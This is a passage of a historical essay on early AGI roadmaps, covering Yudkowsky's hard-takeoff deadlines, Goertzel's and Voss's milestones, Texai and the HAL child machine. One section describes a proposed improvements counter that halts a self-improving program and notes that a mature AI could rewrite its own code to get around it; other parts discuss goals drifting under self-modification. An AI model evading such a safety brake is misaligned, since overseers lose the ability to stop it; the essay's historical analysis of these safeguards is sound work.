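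He had another reason to allow for an early takeoff. He thought he knew how to build many things that would together be sufficient for one, but he did not know which of them were necessary. An AI with other advantages might manage without a faculty that humans need for intelligence, so the absence of that faculty would not show that the system was safe to run. The logic is sound, but it undermines the milestone list as a safety schedule. The final deadline has no fixed place among the steps, so a team could complete every step in order and still miss it. On the safety-minded assumption, that deadline could fall in stage I, before the deadline for structure.

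Computing power makes the deadline even harder to predict. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that when a takeoff becomes possible depends on the available hardware and the AI's skill at rewriting its code, not on how much the AI has learned about Friendliness. If AI took longer to develop, computers would be faster, and a less intelligent system could take off.

### The improvements counter

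He proposed the automatic brake in case of a takeoff that nobody saw coming. He thought Lenat's first run of Eurisko had carried a real, though tiny, risk, because the only safeguard was that a takeoff happened to be impossible. By comparison, physicists on the Manhattan Project took the remote possibility of igniting the atmosphere seriously enough to calculate it.

Yudkowsky proposed a counter for self-improving programs like Eurisko. It goes up by one whenever the program creates a rule of thumb, improves one, adjusts a setting successfully or makes a discovery. If the program normally makes 1,000 improvements a day, 50,000 within 24 hours would set off an alarm. The program checks the counter at every improvement because a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour.

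A more general version counts the improvements made since a programmer last pressed a key to approve them. At 50,000 the program stops seeking improvements, and if the count still reaches 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down. At the normal rate of 1,000 a day, reaching 50,000 would take fifty days, so the team could leave for two weeks and return to a count of about 14,000. At 10,000 an hour, somebody would have to check on the program at least every five hours.

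Yudkowsky pointed out two gaps. The counter tallies improvements without measuring their quality, and it would miss a program that became generally intelligent within its first 50,000 improvements. He estimated that it gave 90% of the possible benefit for 10% of the effort. It was one of the few items in his plans that an outsider could have tested, by feeding the counter fake improvements and checking whether the program stopped. The counter would not restrain a mature AI that could read and rewrite its own code. Such an AI would need to accept the reasons for slowing down, so in the August post he asks for controlled ascent as a goal as well as a piece of software. Even then, he wrote, he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" throughout the ascent.

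### Why Goertzel expected something slower

In *Re: \`friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky (2000) told the Extropians in October that Goertzel seemed to be imagining a superhuman AI that would grow slowly and still operate within a human economy. He hoped to persuade Goertzel that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for one.

Goertzel's posts from that month fit the description. Brian Atkins, a director of the Singularity Institute, forwarded one in which Goertzel (2000) predicted that AI systems on the internet would "mainly grow up to help and serve people". They would not have evolved among predators and prey, so he worried less about their motives than about people who might misuse them. He included part of a forthcoming book that describes a society of Webminds, the AI programs his company was developing. They pay one another for good answers,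 serve commercial customers and shun members that behave selfishly. He thought some might be able to rewrite their own Java code "in a decade or so". In this picture, AIs would already have jobs and something like a social order before they could rewrite themselves.

Yudkowsky (2001) doubted that such a society would have time to form. In *Re: AI over the Internet*, from May 2001, he argued that a "Slow Singularity" requires more of an AI than a hard takeoff does, so by the time machines could bring about the slow version, one of them would already have been able to take off.

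By May 2002 Goertzel had moved closer to Yudkowsky's view. In *Thoughts on AI Morality* (Goertzel, 2002), he called a hard takeoff plausible and expected intelligence to grow exponentially in theory, though nobody could estimate the exponent and unforeseen limits might intervene. He noted that those who believed in a hard takeoff guessed it would take anywhere from minutes to years. But he defined a hard takeoff as starting with a roughly human-level AI that works on its own code, while Yudkowsky's definition allows a much less capable system to start one.

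The reason for the difference came out a month later on SL4, in an argument about whether an AI would find it harder to rewrite its code or to understand human language. Goertzel (2002), in *RE: Seed AI*, quoted Yudkowsky's case that code should be much easier. Yudkowsky argued that an AI "lives right next to source code" and can quickly run experiments on it and judge the results without knowledge of the outside world. It can also find its own solutions using its own concepts, whereas human language depends on human senses and ideas.

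Goertzel replied that most people can talk but cannot program, because programming requires far more complicated inference. Code often nests several conditions, which English sentences rarely do. He also thought that programmers learn much of what they know by reading other people's code and working with experienced colleagues, as mathematicians learn by studying proofs. An AI would need to learn the same way, and he expected it to understand human knowledge "well before" it could drastically improve its own source code.

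How quickly an AI moves past human-level intelligence depends on whether it learns to program or to converse first. If it learns to program first, it is already redesigning itself by the time it can hold a conversation, and little time separates human-level intelligence from something vastly greater. If it learns language first, people have time to teach it while it understands them but can't yet rebuild itself. Goertzel drew this conclusion himself and Yudkowsky agreed, but they disagreed about which order was right. Goertzel's evidence is weaker than it looks because it came from humans, whose brains evolved for talking and not for programming. Yudkowsky's point about easy experiments is valid but limited, because a program can test whether a change makes it faster much more easily than whether the change makes it wiser.

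A year later, Goertzel forecast a "semi-hard takeoff", which he said offered little reassurance. Bill Hibbard (2003), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, quoted this on SL4 and argued for a much longer period, of years or even decades, between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity. He expected hard technical problems to remain and thought a machine would need a lot of experience to learn fine judgements of value. Such a delay would leave time for government regulation, which he favoured. Goertzel agreed that a soft takeoff, unlike a hard one, offers safeguards of that kind.

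### Whether the goals would last

Goertzel had praised *Creating Friendly AI* as "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years", but he doubted that an AI that met Yudkowsky's deadlines would stay friendly. Yudkowsky argued that an AI whose top goal is Friendliness will choose changes that keep it friendly. In *Thoughts on AI Morality*, Goertzel objected that minds tend to organise themselves with abstract ideas at the top and concrete ones below. He considered "be good to humans" a concrete goal, and a rather unnatural one for a machine, so he expected repeated self-modification to dislodge it. He admitted that his theory of mind was only a hypothesis and that neither he nor Yudkowsky could calculate the odds.

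Goertzel's alternative also has a timing problem. He thought programmers could build in abstract values, such as creating new patterns, because a young system can measure them mathematically. But it cannot value life or happiness until it has formed those concepts from experience, and by then, he warned, it will probably have a complex, self-organising mind that is hard for anyone to adjust. He therefore preferred to train it by giving it pleasure in the company of happy people, and he thought values taught this way had "at least a prayer" of surviving. Yudkowsky thought safety work had to be finished before a certain point, whereas Goertzel thought some of it could not begin until the system was fairly advanced.

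### What counts as self-modification?

All these deadlines depend on people being able to tell one kind of self-modification from another. SL4 subscribers discussed that question in late February 2002, in the thread *Seed AI milestones*. The evidence for what Goertzel and another subscriber, Eugene Leitl, wrote there comes from quotations in other people's replies.

Goertzel distinguished three kinds of self-modification by analogy with the brain. A human brain keeps its low-level learning mechanisms fixed but learns new ways to learn and to represent knowledge. An "uber-brain" could also add new neurotransmitters or change how its neurons conduct signals. The most radical kind of brain could rebuild itself molecule by molecule and replace its neurons with something else. He called these categories crude and said he might formalise them mathematically, perhaps the following month.

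In *Re: Seed AI milestones*, Yudkowsky (2002) reduced the three kinds to two. He matched the ordinary brain with weak self-improvement, in which a process of fixed power works on a growing store of material. Human culture is an example, since each generation knows more than the last but has much the same brain. He matched the other two brains with strong self-improvement, in which the improving process itself gets better. The uber-brain consciously modifies the content of its mind, and the self-rebuilding brain modifies its source code. He also warned against using the roughly exponential growth of culture or of the human lineage to predict strong self-improvement, which might start more slowly than exponential growth and later overtake it.

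Goertzel's and Yudkowsky's schemes do not match exactly, because the ordinary brain Goertzel describes learns better ways to learn. Part of the process that improves it therefore improves too, and Yudkowsky's scheme has no obvious place for that.

Christian Szegedy (2002), of the University of Bonn, doubted that Goertzel's kinds differ in principle. Nearly every reasonably complex system is a universal computer, which can imitate any other given enough time and memory. Rebuilding a brain out of new material can therefore make some computations more efficient, but it can't make new ones possible. To show that the kinds really differ, someone would have to describe relevant tasks precisely, choose measures of efficiency, and demonstrate a difference on those measures. Szegedy thought demonstrating a difference was almost hopeless for most tasks, because it requires proving that a system cannot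 do the task in fewer steps. He added that complexity theorists would already be talking about such results if Goertzel had them.

Goertzel (2002) returned to the subject the following month in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*. He gave informal definitions and wrote that he had done no calculations or proofs with the formal ones. He now distinguished changes in a system's state that make it more intelligent from changes in how it operates that do so. He then tried to define a deeper kind of change, to the system's basic components, using the example of a person with a brain chip that multiplies two nine- or ten-digit numbers in a tenth of a second. He was unsure how this differs in kind from learning a new skill, which also makes new things possible, and the difference seemed to him "mainly one of extent".

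That concedes much of Szegedy's point, although Goertzel did not mention him. Goertzel still ordered self-changes by the layer they affect. A computer system has layers, from the hardware up through the operating system and programming language to the AI program and its most easily changed parts, and intelligent changes to lower layers tend to have larger effects. He also argued that any finite physical system has a ceiling on its intelligence unless it changes its components. Nine years later, in *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features*, Goertzel (2011) treated self-programming as a matter of degree. In his account, a system programs itself when it learns about the features that matter most to its intelligence, and the set of those features has no sharp boundary.

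### A milestone that would meet Szegedy's demands

A researcher only has to run a particular system to show that it has reached the milestone of improving itself. A theorem that one kind of system must always beat another is harder to establish, because the proof has to cover every possible system of each kind.

Suppose a system must find the shortest route through a maze and is measured by its average time per correct answer on a fixed computer. The team makes three copies and gives each the same practice mazes and 100 hours. The first copy may remember what it learns about mazes but may not alter its procedures. The second may rewrite its high-level procedures, and the third may also rewrite its source code. An outsider then supplies 200 new mazes. The team reaches the milestone if the second copy solves them all in at most half the time the first copy needs, and does the same on an unrelated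 task such as school timetabling.

The first copy might take 60 seconds a maze, the second 20 and the third 5. If the second copy spent eight hours (28,800 seconds) rewriting itself, it would make up that time after 720 mazes, at 40 seconds saved on each. The third copy's result would show that access to the source code helped this system on this task. It would not prove that the access was necessary, because a cleverer rewriting of procedures might have done as well. Szegedy thought that sort of claim nearly impossible to prove.

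A second round could test for strong self-improvement. The team asks both the original system and the improved one to halve the improved system's time on mazes and timetables again. If the original needs ten hours to find the changes and the improved system needs five, the system has become better at finding improvements. If both need ten, it has only become better at those tasks. The outsider can supply the mazes and time the runs, but someone with access to the code has to confirm what each copy was free to change.

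### The complexity barrier and Novamente's plan

Leitl objected that nobody would get as far as such a test. Samantha Atkins (2002) quoted him as saying that there is a limit to how complex a system any programmer can build, that a team's limit is not much higher, and that a large team's may be lower. General intelligence needs a very complex system, so Leitl predicted that engineers who wrote an AI explicitly, without evolutionary or other random methods, would fall short. He saw no reason to expect that writing down the knowledge of human experts would work better than it had for Lenat.

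Atkins answered that engineers routinely get past this barrier by dividing a system into parts. The parts and their interactions have to be simple enough to understand, which usually takes a very good architect. For the remaining complexity, she said, "So we do a seed," meaning that people would build what they could and let it grow.

Her reply is right about ordinary software, but a mind may not divide so neatly, as Yudkowsky himself had warned the previous July. The seed also helps only if a system simple enough for people to build is already clever enough to improve itself. Atkins saw some of the difficulty, writing that even human experts had few methods for improving software toward a goal and that the best designers relied partly on an artistic sense. But she thought most programs could become ten times better without much specialised knowledge. People leave them alone because they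 are afraid of breaking something, or cannot prove that they haven't.

Goertzel planned to keep the complexity manageable by limiting what the system could rewrite. In the first self-modification experiments, Novamente would leave its C++ source code alone and rewrite its "schema", the procedures that control its thinking. These would be written in Sasha, a simpler high-level language named after his late collaborator Sasha Chislenko. He expected schema in the first version to run about a hundred times slower than equivalent C++ programs. He had a fairly detailed design for a second version that would be only about ten times slower, a slowdown he considered well worth accepting.

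These experiments would have ranked near the bottom of Yudkowsky's scale. The fixed C++ corresponds to the brain's fixed machinery, and the schema to the ways of learning a brain can acquire, so he might have classed them as learning. They might still have produced large gains. To sort 10,000 items, a crude method takes about 100 million steps and a good one takes about 133,000, about 750 times fewer. A system that found the good method would finish sooner even if it ran a hundred times slower.

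Leitl thought that a system bootstrapping itself needs more computing power, so "nonchalance" about losing touch with the hardware sounded very wrong to him. Atkins sided with Goertzel. She saw improving a program's ideas and making it run faster as separate jobs, and said that confusing them had "killed many a project". She thought people and the AI's upper layers should work in a clear, expressive language, and that automatic tools could recover at least part of the lost speed later. Leitl still called the plan "a genuinely interesting experiment" and asked Goertzel to let the list know how it went.

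## What did Peter Voss plan to test before language and logic?

Peter Voss wanted to start with a system that could neither program nor talk, whereas Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed about whether an AI would learn to program before it learned to talk. In "Essentials of general intelligence", the chapter he put online in August 2002, Voss expected an AI to improve itself early on by gathering knowledge with basic skills written by its programmers. Much later, it would understand its own design well enough to improve it deliberately. The tests he described all concern gathering knowledge, at roughly the level of an animal.

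### Why he began with animals

Voss thought the main difficulty in AGI was matching the way "higher primates or young children" learn concepts. He used "concept" to mean a flexible category that the learner forms from what it senses, with blurred edges that shift with context. Once a machine could learn like this, he expected human-level thought to need only "modest structural improvements". He cited the small genetic differences between humans and other higher animals, the short time in which those differences evolved, and findings from developmental psychology. He added that psychologists were finding general pattern processing underneath all the higher mental functions. He therefore considered robotics, language and formal logic "a costly sideshow" at this stage.

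This evidence is weaker than Voss made it sound. The short time since people and chimpanzees diverged limits how many changes separate them, but one of those changes might still be very hard for an engineer to find.

The plan also assumes that higher cognition needs no new foundational functions, a claim Voss himself called controversial. He thought a system needed to recognise patterns, relate them to one another, learn actions, evaluate feedback about its goals, and adjust its own settings. He expected abstract thought, language and logic to be elaborations of these abilities. He promised to return to the point but later gave little more than a list of the elaborations. Many linguists, following Noam Chomsky, believed that people are born with special machinery for grammar. If they are right, a project could pass every animal-level test and still lack something it needs for language, and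 the team could not tell this from the results.

Voss left out robots mainly to save time and money, since he thought a team could test most aspects of AGI in a simulated world. He also argued that rich senses and movement are not essential to intelligence, giving Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking as examples. These examples don't quite prove his point, because Keller had a sense of touch and could see and hear until she was nineteen months old, and Hawking was able-bodied throughout his childhood.

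### The development path

Voss listed five steps for his company, Adaptive A.I. Inc.:

1. a development framework;
2. a memory core and the structure of its interfaces;
3. the individual components of basic cognition;
4. low-level cognition with those components working together;
5. increasing levels of functionality.

He gave only these headings, but his description of the software explains most of them. The framework had three parts: a central store of patterns, a set of virtual sensors and actuators that he called "probes", and a two-dimensional world for training and testing the system. The prototype ran on one ordinary PC with a 2 GHz processor and 512 megabytes of memory.

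The first three steps are pieces of the company's software, so nobody outside it could have checked them. Voss called testing the components together "a key milestone", and in December 2002 he was hiring for it. In *Seeking additional team members for AGI project*, Voss (2002) sought one or two full-time people in Los Angeles to design, run and analyse training and testing tasks. He offered mostly equity and "satisfaction", with little cash.

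In the version of the chapter printed in 2007, Voss wrote that the company had reached the milestone "when we started testing" and was now focusing on the fifth step. By that wording, a team reaches the milestone when it begins the tests, however badly the system does. He described the same test domains as before and reported no results for them. In 2002 he wrote that the prototype could process several complex patterns a second with well over a million stored features, but in the printed version he reduced that number to hundreds of thousands without explanation.

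### Three tests in a simulated world

Voss offered three sample applications as an initial way to evaluate an AGI. His descriptions are short but detailed enough that another team could build something similar.

The *adaptive security monitor* watches video screens and alarm panels for a site such as a factory. It has to report green when everything is normal, yellow for a minor or known disturbance, and red for a major or unknown one. It learns the normal state by observing the site for a while, learns yellow from examples, and treats everything else as red. It usually scans at low resolution, and must learn to look more closely when something seems wrong so that it can tell yellow from red.

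A tester might let the system watch a simulated factory with two moving conveyor belts, then show it several examples of an open gate, labelled yellow. The test would mix normal scenes with new views of the gate and with events the system has never seen, such as a truck inside the fence. The tester would then replace the factory with an office building, because Voss required the system to adapt to a totally different site by exposure alone.

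Reporting red is the hard part, because the system never gets an example of it and has to notice that something is unfamiliar. Voss set no limit on false alarms, so a system could catch every intruder by reporting red whenever a shadow moved.

The *sight assistant* controls a movable "eye" in a set of simulated rooms. A trainer teaches it spoken commands for moving the eye and spoken names for the things it sees. The assistant must then obey the commands reliably and name at least a hundred objects, which vary in colour, size, shape and movement and appear against different backgrounds. It must also learn new rooms, objects and words easily. Guessing among a hundred names would succeed about once in a hundred tries, so even a modest score would be well above chance. The test involves hardly any language, and no grammar, because the system only has to link a word such as "left" to a movement,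 much as a dog does with "sit".

In the *maze explorer*, the system steers a creature through a world of objects, some moving and some solid. Each group of objects is good or bad for the creature, and the system has to learn which by exploring. It must then steer around obstacles and bad objects to reach hidden good ones. Suppose blue objects are bad. After running into a few, the creature should avoid a blue object even if its shape is new. If the tester then makes blue objects good and green ones bad, the creature should change its habits without a programmer's help. An operator can also train the system to do tricks on command.

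### What counts as a pass

Voss wrote that other people's programs had done these tasks "many times before" and that doing them again would be no breakthrough. He thought it would be significant, and unique, for one system to do all of them without being programmed or tuned for any particular one. In a lecture three years later, Voss (2006) used the same criterion to distinguish AGI from conventional AI, in which people program the knowledge and skills instead of letting the system learn them.

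Ranking projects by performance alone would favor the wrong one. Suppose one company writes three separate programs that get 99% on the monitor, 98% on the sight assistant and 97% in the maze, and another has a single engine that gets 80%, 75% and 70% after training. Only the engine meets Voss's criterion. He expected generality to lower performance on individual tasks. If IBM had also designed Deep Blue to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose diseases, he wrote, it would not have become chess champion. But the criterion also needs a minimum score, because an engine that gets 5% on everything has no task-specific programming either. Voss asked only that the system perform "reliably".

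The criterion is an internal milestone, and an outside critic could not have checked it by reading the code because Voss withheld some of the algorithms, which belonged to the company. The critic could still have checked much of it by testing the engine. The company would hand over a copy, with its settings fixed, before learning what the tasks were. The critic would then build new versions of the three tests and add a fourth task of a kind Voss had not mentioned, perhaps sorting parcels. A program written for mazes would be useless at that task. Trainers could show the engine examples and reward it, but nobody could edit its code or settings between tasks.

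People would still disagree about what counts as programming. Voss's probes contained "programmable feature extractors", which pick out aspects of a scene for the engine to learn from. If colour separates good objects from bad in the maze, an engineer who writes an extractor to measure colour has done part of the task. Voss's team could also create actions in advance with a configuration script, though the system could learn them too. A fair test would therefore use the same engine, probes and scripts throughout.

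The same problem arose with ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the official leaderboard gave every model the same instructions and did not allow custom software around it. A trial with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones, shows why. With hand-made supporting software, the model scored 97.1% on an environment the software's developers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* later used either of two standard sets of supporting software, which help a model keep notes or reuse its earlier work in any environment. Voss needed to draw a similar line between help with one task and help with all of them.

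### From retained context to logic

After the three tests, Voss planned to give the system larger and more detailed versions of the same tasks and to add higher abilities. He thought the higher abilities mattered far more, and listed ten of them. The list runs roughly from simple to abstract, though he did not say the order was strict.

In Voss's design, recognising one pattern makes related patterns easier to recognise, and the system would first learn to keep this context active for longer. It would then handle more complex sequences of events, which would help it anticipate what comes next, and begin to process patterns without outside input, a rudimentary form of thinking. The fourth step is deduction, which the system would perform by activating selected concepts. Next it would learn to sort things by any property it chose, carry out more complex behaviour, and form abstract concepts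 and merge existing ones. Language comes eighth, followed by greater awareness and control of the system's own internal states, and finally logic and other methods of solving problems.

Deduction therefore appears six places before logic. Presumably Voss meant that a system, like a person, can draw conclusions long before it learns the formal rules for doing so. He gave no tests for any of the ten, so the roadmap is most detailed at the animal level, where he thought the real difficulty lay. If his controversial assumption is wrong, detail at that level is less useful than detail at the other end of the roadmap would have been.

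### No agreed measure, and the danger of drift

Voss admitted he had no absolute measure of success. The field was so young, he wrote, that it had no agreed definitions of low-level general intelligence, "let alone tests or measures". He expected to develop better ones as the project went on. Until then, he would judge the system by its ability to acquire and adapt the knowledge and skills needed for many goals in many domains.

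The field was also very small. In what he called a caricature, Voss wrote that 80% of AI researchers did not believe in general intelligence, 80% of the rest thought a human-level machine was impossible or very distant, 80% of those remaining worked on specialised projects, and 80% of those left had a poor conceptual framework. That would leave 16 of every 10,000 researchers.

Voss also cited the lack of a measure as one argument against evolving an AI by trial and error. No known function measures general intelligence on a single scale, so an evolutionary program would have nothing to select for. Human engineers have foresight and can reason about a design, but they also need a way to tell whether their changes helped.

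Voss wrote that even projects with a sound theory easily lose focus, because they chase customers, aim for needlessly high performance, worry about biological realism or attempt advanced functions too early. He considered a clear path to human-level intelligence "a powerful antidote" to this, and thought it would help people stay motivated.

Voss's roadmap did not keep his own company to its plan. *Job* (Dienes, 2005) advertised for a chief technical officer to build an engine that would not be tied to any one commercial application. Within a few years the company had gone commercial, and Voss said in Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI* that this had "essentially halted" its AGI research. In *The Secret is Out*, Voss wrote that during a later turn to business, around 2019, his team had added many hand-crafted rules for call centres, which his 2002 criterion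 forbade. He knew at the time that this was a detour, so the roadmap may have helped him recognise when he had departed from it.

### Texai: conversation first

Stephen Reed planned to start with language, which Voss wanted to postpone. Reed had spent seven years at Cycorp, whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand into an enormous database called Cyc. He left in August 2006 to build an open-source AI, Texai. In *Roadmap for the Texai project*, Reed (2007) told an AGI discussion group in December 2007 that he had posted a roadmap leading to the Singularity. The roadmap began with a system that could converse in English. Next came a network of many agents in a hierarchy of control, an idea from the engineer James Albus. People would teach the agents by talking to them.

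Reed's motive was much like Voss's. In a message that Ben Goertzel (2007) quoted that April, Reed wrote that he hoped to explain new tasks to the program in ordinary English instead of coding them. He would write the first grammar rules by hand, and the system would learn the rest from its teachers. He planned to test it on the example phrases in a standard English grammar book, which would have made a good behavioural milestone because anyone with the book could check the result.

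In *Bootstrap Dialog*, Reed (2008) gave an example of how the lessons might go. The system reads "The book is on neuroscience" and objects that neuroscience is not a physical location. Its teacher explains that "on" can mean "about", and the system asks whether this applies to other subjects, such as astronomy. Later it takes "the book is on fire" to mean that the book is about fire, and the teacher corrects it. Reed had not yet shown that a system could learn this way, and presented the conversation as something for future experiments to try.

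Voss would have objected that such a system does not know what a book or a fire is. He held that concepts get their meaning from the senses, whereas Reed put off connecting most words to perception. Texai would learn most words from dictionary definitions, and at first it would directly perceive only its teachers and what they typed. Reed granted that defining words by other words might seem "circular and shallow", but thought it would be enough to answer questions better than a search engine could, and that learning practical skills would soon follow.

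Jim Lewis, another member of the group, thought the plan too ambitious and preferred to see progress on single components. He disliked Cyc's method because he thought people should program a machine to acquire knowledge, not program the knowledge itself. Reed agreed with that aim but still expected to enter some facts about verbs by hand to make the first conversations work. Reed called his reliance on symbolic logic "a disputed hypothesis" and said that a compelling dialogue system would make the rest of the roadmap more plausible. He was still on that step more than four years later, when a conference listing, Sched's *Artificial Intelligence Entrepreneur* (2012), described his approach as "to first construct" the dialogue system.

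## Can the stages of a child's growth serve as milestones?

Voss wanted perception before language and Reed wanted language first, but neither could cite a system that had reached general intelligence in his order. Children do reach it, and psychologists have spent decades studying the order in which their abilities develop. In MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum calls the child the only known learning system that reliably grows into full human intelligence. He thinks understanding how this happens would give AI a roadmap.

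Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that programmers simulate a child's mind and then educate it. Some researchers still pursue this "child machine", which Proudfoot (2017) describes as one that could point, smile and recognise its carer's face. In the early 2000s, Goertzel and a company in Israel each turned the idea into milestones. Goertzel defined his stages mainly by how the system reasons internally, while the company judged its program only by what it typed.

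### From Piaget to Novamente

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget divided childhood into four stages, which the University of Saskatchewan's *Piaget’s Theory of Cognitive Development* lists with rough ages. In the sensorimotor stage, until about two, children know the world through their senses and actions. In the preoperational stage, from two to seven, they use words and pretend, but their logic is weak. In the concrete operational stage, from seven to about eleven, they reason logically about things they can see or handle. In the formal operational stage, after about eleven, they can reason about abstractions and hypotheses.

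One early achievement is object permanence, the knowledge that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. Piaget believed babies first grasp this at about eight months, according to Lumen Learning's course on child development. A tester can hide a toy under a cloth and see whether the baby looks for it.

Goertzel planned to raise Novamente in much the same way. In a published talk, Goertzel (2007) described a simulated 3D world, built on a video game engine, in which the AI controlled one humanoid figure and a human teacher controlled another. The teacher could type to the AI, play fetch with it, or hide an object to see whether it remembered that the object existed. Goertzel chose a simulation over a robot because it cost less and suited a team spread across several places. The AI's figure still walked awkwardly, and the team had done little work on language.

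In *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting*, Goertzel explained that the system would treat fetch as two smaller goals, getting the ball and delivering it. Goals in his design pay for attention and processing time with an artificial currency. Fetch needs both steps, so if it has 10 units to spend, the steps must share them. If a goal can be reached in either of two ways, the system can promise all 10 units to each and pay whichever claims them first.

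A programmer could script fetch in an afternoon, so Goertzel wanted to know whether learning one game made related games easier to learn. In his example, a system that had learned to play repeated Easter egg hunts, in which one player hides eggs and others look for them, should then learn hide-and-seek faster than an otherwise similar system without that experience. If the first needed 40 rounds and the second needed 100, the first had learned something general from the egg hunts. He pointed out that the best possible egg-hunting program would probably learn much less from the game than a child does.

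His long-term goal was an "artificial scientist". He hypothesized that science needs no mental mechanisms beyond those a system needs to hunt for eggs in a robust, adaptive and socially aware way. This is close to Voss's assumption that abstract thought extends animal abilities, and it carries the same risk.

### What counts as moving up a stage

By 2007 Goertzel and his colleague Stephan Vladimir Bugaj had defined four stages for AI systems that reason with uncertain knowledge: infantile, concrete, formal and reflexive. They described each stage both by outward achievements and by how the system controls its own inference. The scheme has no separate preoperational stage, and its reflexive stage goes beyond Piaget's stages. *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2014) gave a later version of the scheme.

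An uncertain inference system needs a way to represent facts and how certain each one is, along with rules for drawing conclusions. It also needs inference control, which determines what inferences to make and in what order. Goertzel and colleagues considered control the subtlest part. People apply logical rules slowly and make mistakes, but they are very good at choosing which line of reasoning to pursue.

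| Stage | How the system controls its inference | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Infantile | It follows simple control procedures that programmers wrote. | Explore by trial and error, form habits, carry out short plans |
| Concrete | It adapts its control to experience, handling a new case as it handled similar ones. | Follow longer chains of reasoning |
| Formal | It reasons about inference control itself and tests its conclusions. | Experiment scientifically, model other minds, reason abstractly |
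| Reflexive | It can change its own internal structures. | Modify itself fully |

Suppose the teacher puts a ball in a box, carries the box behind a sofa and asks for the ball. The system has 20 facts about the scene, which make 190 possible pairs. To work out how to fetch the ball, it has to choose the right pair to combine three times in a row. The system must conclude that the ball moves with the box, then that the ball is behind the sofa, and then that the system itself should walk around the sofa.

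An infantile system tries the pairs in an order its programmers fixed. If the right pair could be anywhere in that order, the system tries about 95 pairs for each step, or nearly 290 in all, ignoring the new facts it adds as it goes. The next day the teacher puts a doll in a basket and carries it behind a curtain, and the new search takes about as long. A concrete-stage system would have stored the fact that following the container worked and would start there, so it might need only ten pairs.

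Both systems find the doll, but the evidence that one has reached a higher stage is that it needs fewer inferences for a new case, although nobody has changed its control code. Someone timing the systems might notice the improvement but could not rule out a faster computer or a stored answer. They would have to read the log of inferences, so this is largely an internal milestone, even though the task is one for young children.

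The stages also don't line up neatly with children's ages. Goertzel and colleagues placed object permanence on the border between infantile and concrete thought, but Piaget dated it to eight months, more than a year before the end of his first stage. They also found it ironic that inference engines already have strong formal reasoning built in. A logic-based system therefore starts with rules that Piaget's children master last, but Goertzel and colleagues wrote that it lacks the skill to use them well.

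In the 2007 talk, Goertzel said Novamente was "still at the infantile stage" and should master each stage before going on to the next, but he gave no criterion for mastery. He thought a fully functional artificial infant was about a year away with more funding, and would take seven to ten person-years of programming and testing. His three full-time people would need about 2.3 to 3.3 years to do that, even if the work divided perfectly.

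He later worked on tests for systems at this level. *AGI Intelligence Testing* (Goertzel, 2008) proposed a set of "AGI Preschool Tests" for AIs with a physical or simulated body in a world like ours. He thought that a system taught entirely through text might need very different tests. *AGI Preschool* (Bugaj and Goertzel, 2009) described virtual preschools in which people could both teach and test AIs.

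### A child machine with a language age

The Israeli company Artificial Intelligence NV, also known as Ai Research, was raising a program called HAL through typed conversation, without a simulated body. *Creating AI* (Treister-Goren and Hutchens, 2001) described how Jason Hutchens's research department built general learning algorithms and Anat Treister-Goren's training department taught the resulting program without looking inside it. The company took this approach from behaviourism, the school of psychology that studies observable behaviour and avoids speculating about hidden mental structures.

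HAL contained two main statistical models. One predicted the next character from the earlier text, and the other learned which outputs tended to earn a reward. HAL discovered words by joining two symbols into a longer one. It could also group two symbols into a class, so that what it had learned about a common word could help it with a rare one. It could undo a combination that turned out badly. When HAL typed something wrong, the trainer deleted the bad part and typed a better ending. The program treated the characters she kept as rewarded and the point where her deletions began as punished.

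The trainers compared HAL's conversations with norms for children's language, using software that researchers apply to transcripts of children. Two of their measures were vocabulary size and mean length of utterance, roughly the number of words a child says at a time. At the first milestone, HAL used about 10 words, mostly nouns, and responded relevantly to about 60. Its mean length of utterance was 1.5. It also babbled and imitated, answering "ba" with "baba". A professional psycholinguist read an unedited transcript and concluded that HAL conversed like a child of fifteen months.

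These are respectable measurements that another team could have repeated, but they don't support Treister-Goren and Hutchens's claim that HAL had passed the Turing test at the level of a fifteen-month-old. In Turing's test, a judge has to tell a machine from a person. This judge didn't compare HAL with a child, and the paper calls her "unsuspecting" but also reports that she knew HAL was a program. BBC News nevertheless reported in 2001 that HAL had "fooled experts into believing it was a human".

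The company could easily have run a fairer test by giving a judge 20 unlabelled transcripts, with a coin toss deciding whether each came from HAL or a child. A judge who was guessing would get 15 or more right only about once in 50 attempts, so that score would be good evidence that the judge could tell HAL from a child.

The psycholinguist's report also shows how easily adults interpret a program's text as a child's speech. When the trainer asked HAL to say "book", it answered "block". She explained that the two words sound similar to a child, because the *l* glides into the vowel. But HAL could not hear or speak, and communicated only in typed text. She also credited it with naming objects in its immediate environment, although that environment contained no objects.

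By the second milestone, HAL was combining words, as children do at about eighteen months. When told that daddy was at work, it replied "daddy work byebye". In a conversation about packing food for the park, it said "monkeys eat bananas", which it had picked up in an earlier conversation about the zoo. Treister-Goren and Hutchens offered an extract as evidence but reported no outside assessment.

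The next steps were to follow the same norms up to adulthood. The Tribune (2001) reported in August that the company, run by the entrepreneur Jack Dunietz, aimed to have an "adult" program that could pass the Turing test within ten years. Hutchens also expected the work to take about a decade, according to *Israeli Baby Computer Learning to Be an Adult*, a news story that Molloy sent to the Extropians a month after answering Jones. In June 2004 a blogger copied Ai Research's "About Ai" page, where the company still promised success "within the next 10 years". The company may have pushed back its deadline, or it may have left the page unchanged, so that readers could no longer tell when the ten years began.

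In *Re: Israeli Baby Computer Learning to Be an Adult*, Yudkowsky (2001) put HAL's chance of passing within ten years at zero unless the company adopted a completely new theory. The company had not published its theory, so he admitted that he was judging from fragments, but he guessed that the babbling would not scale up into something more complex.

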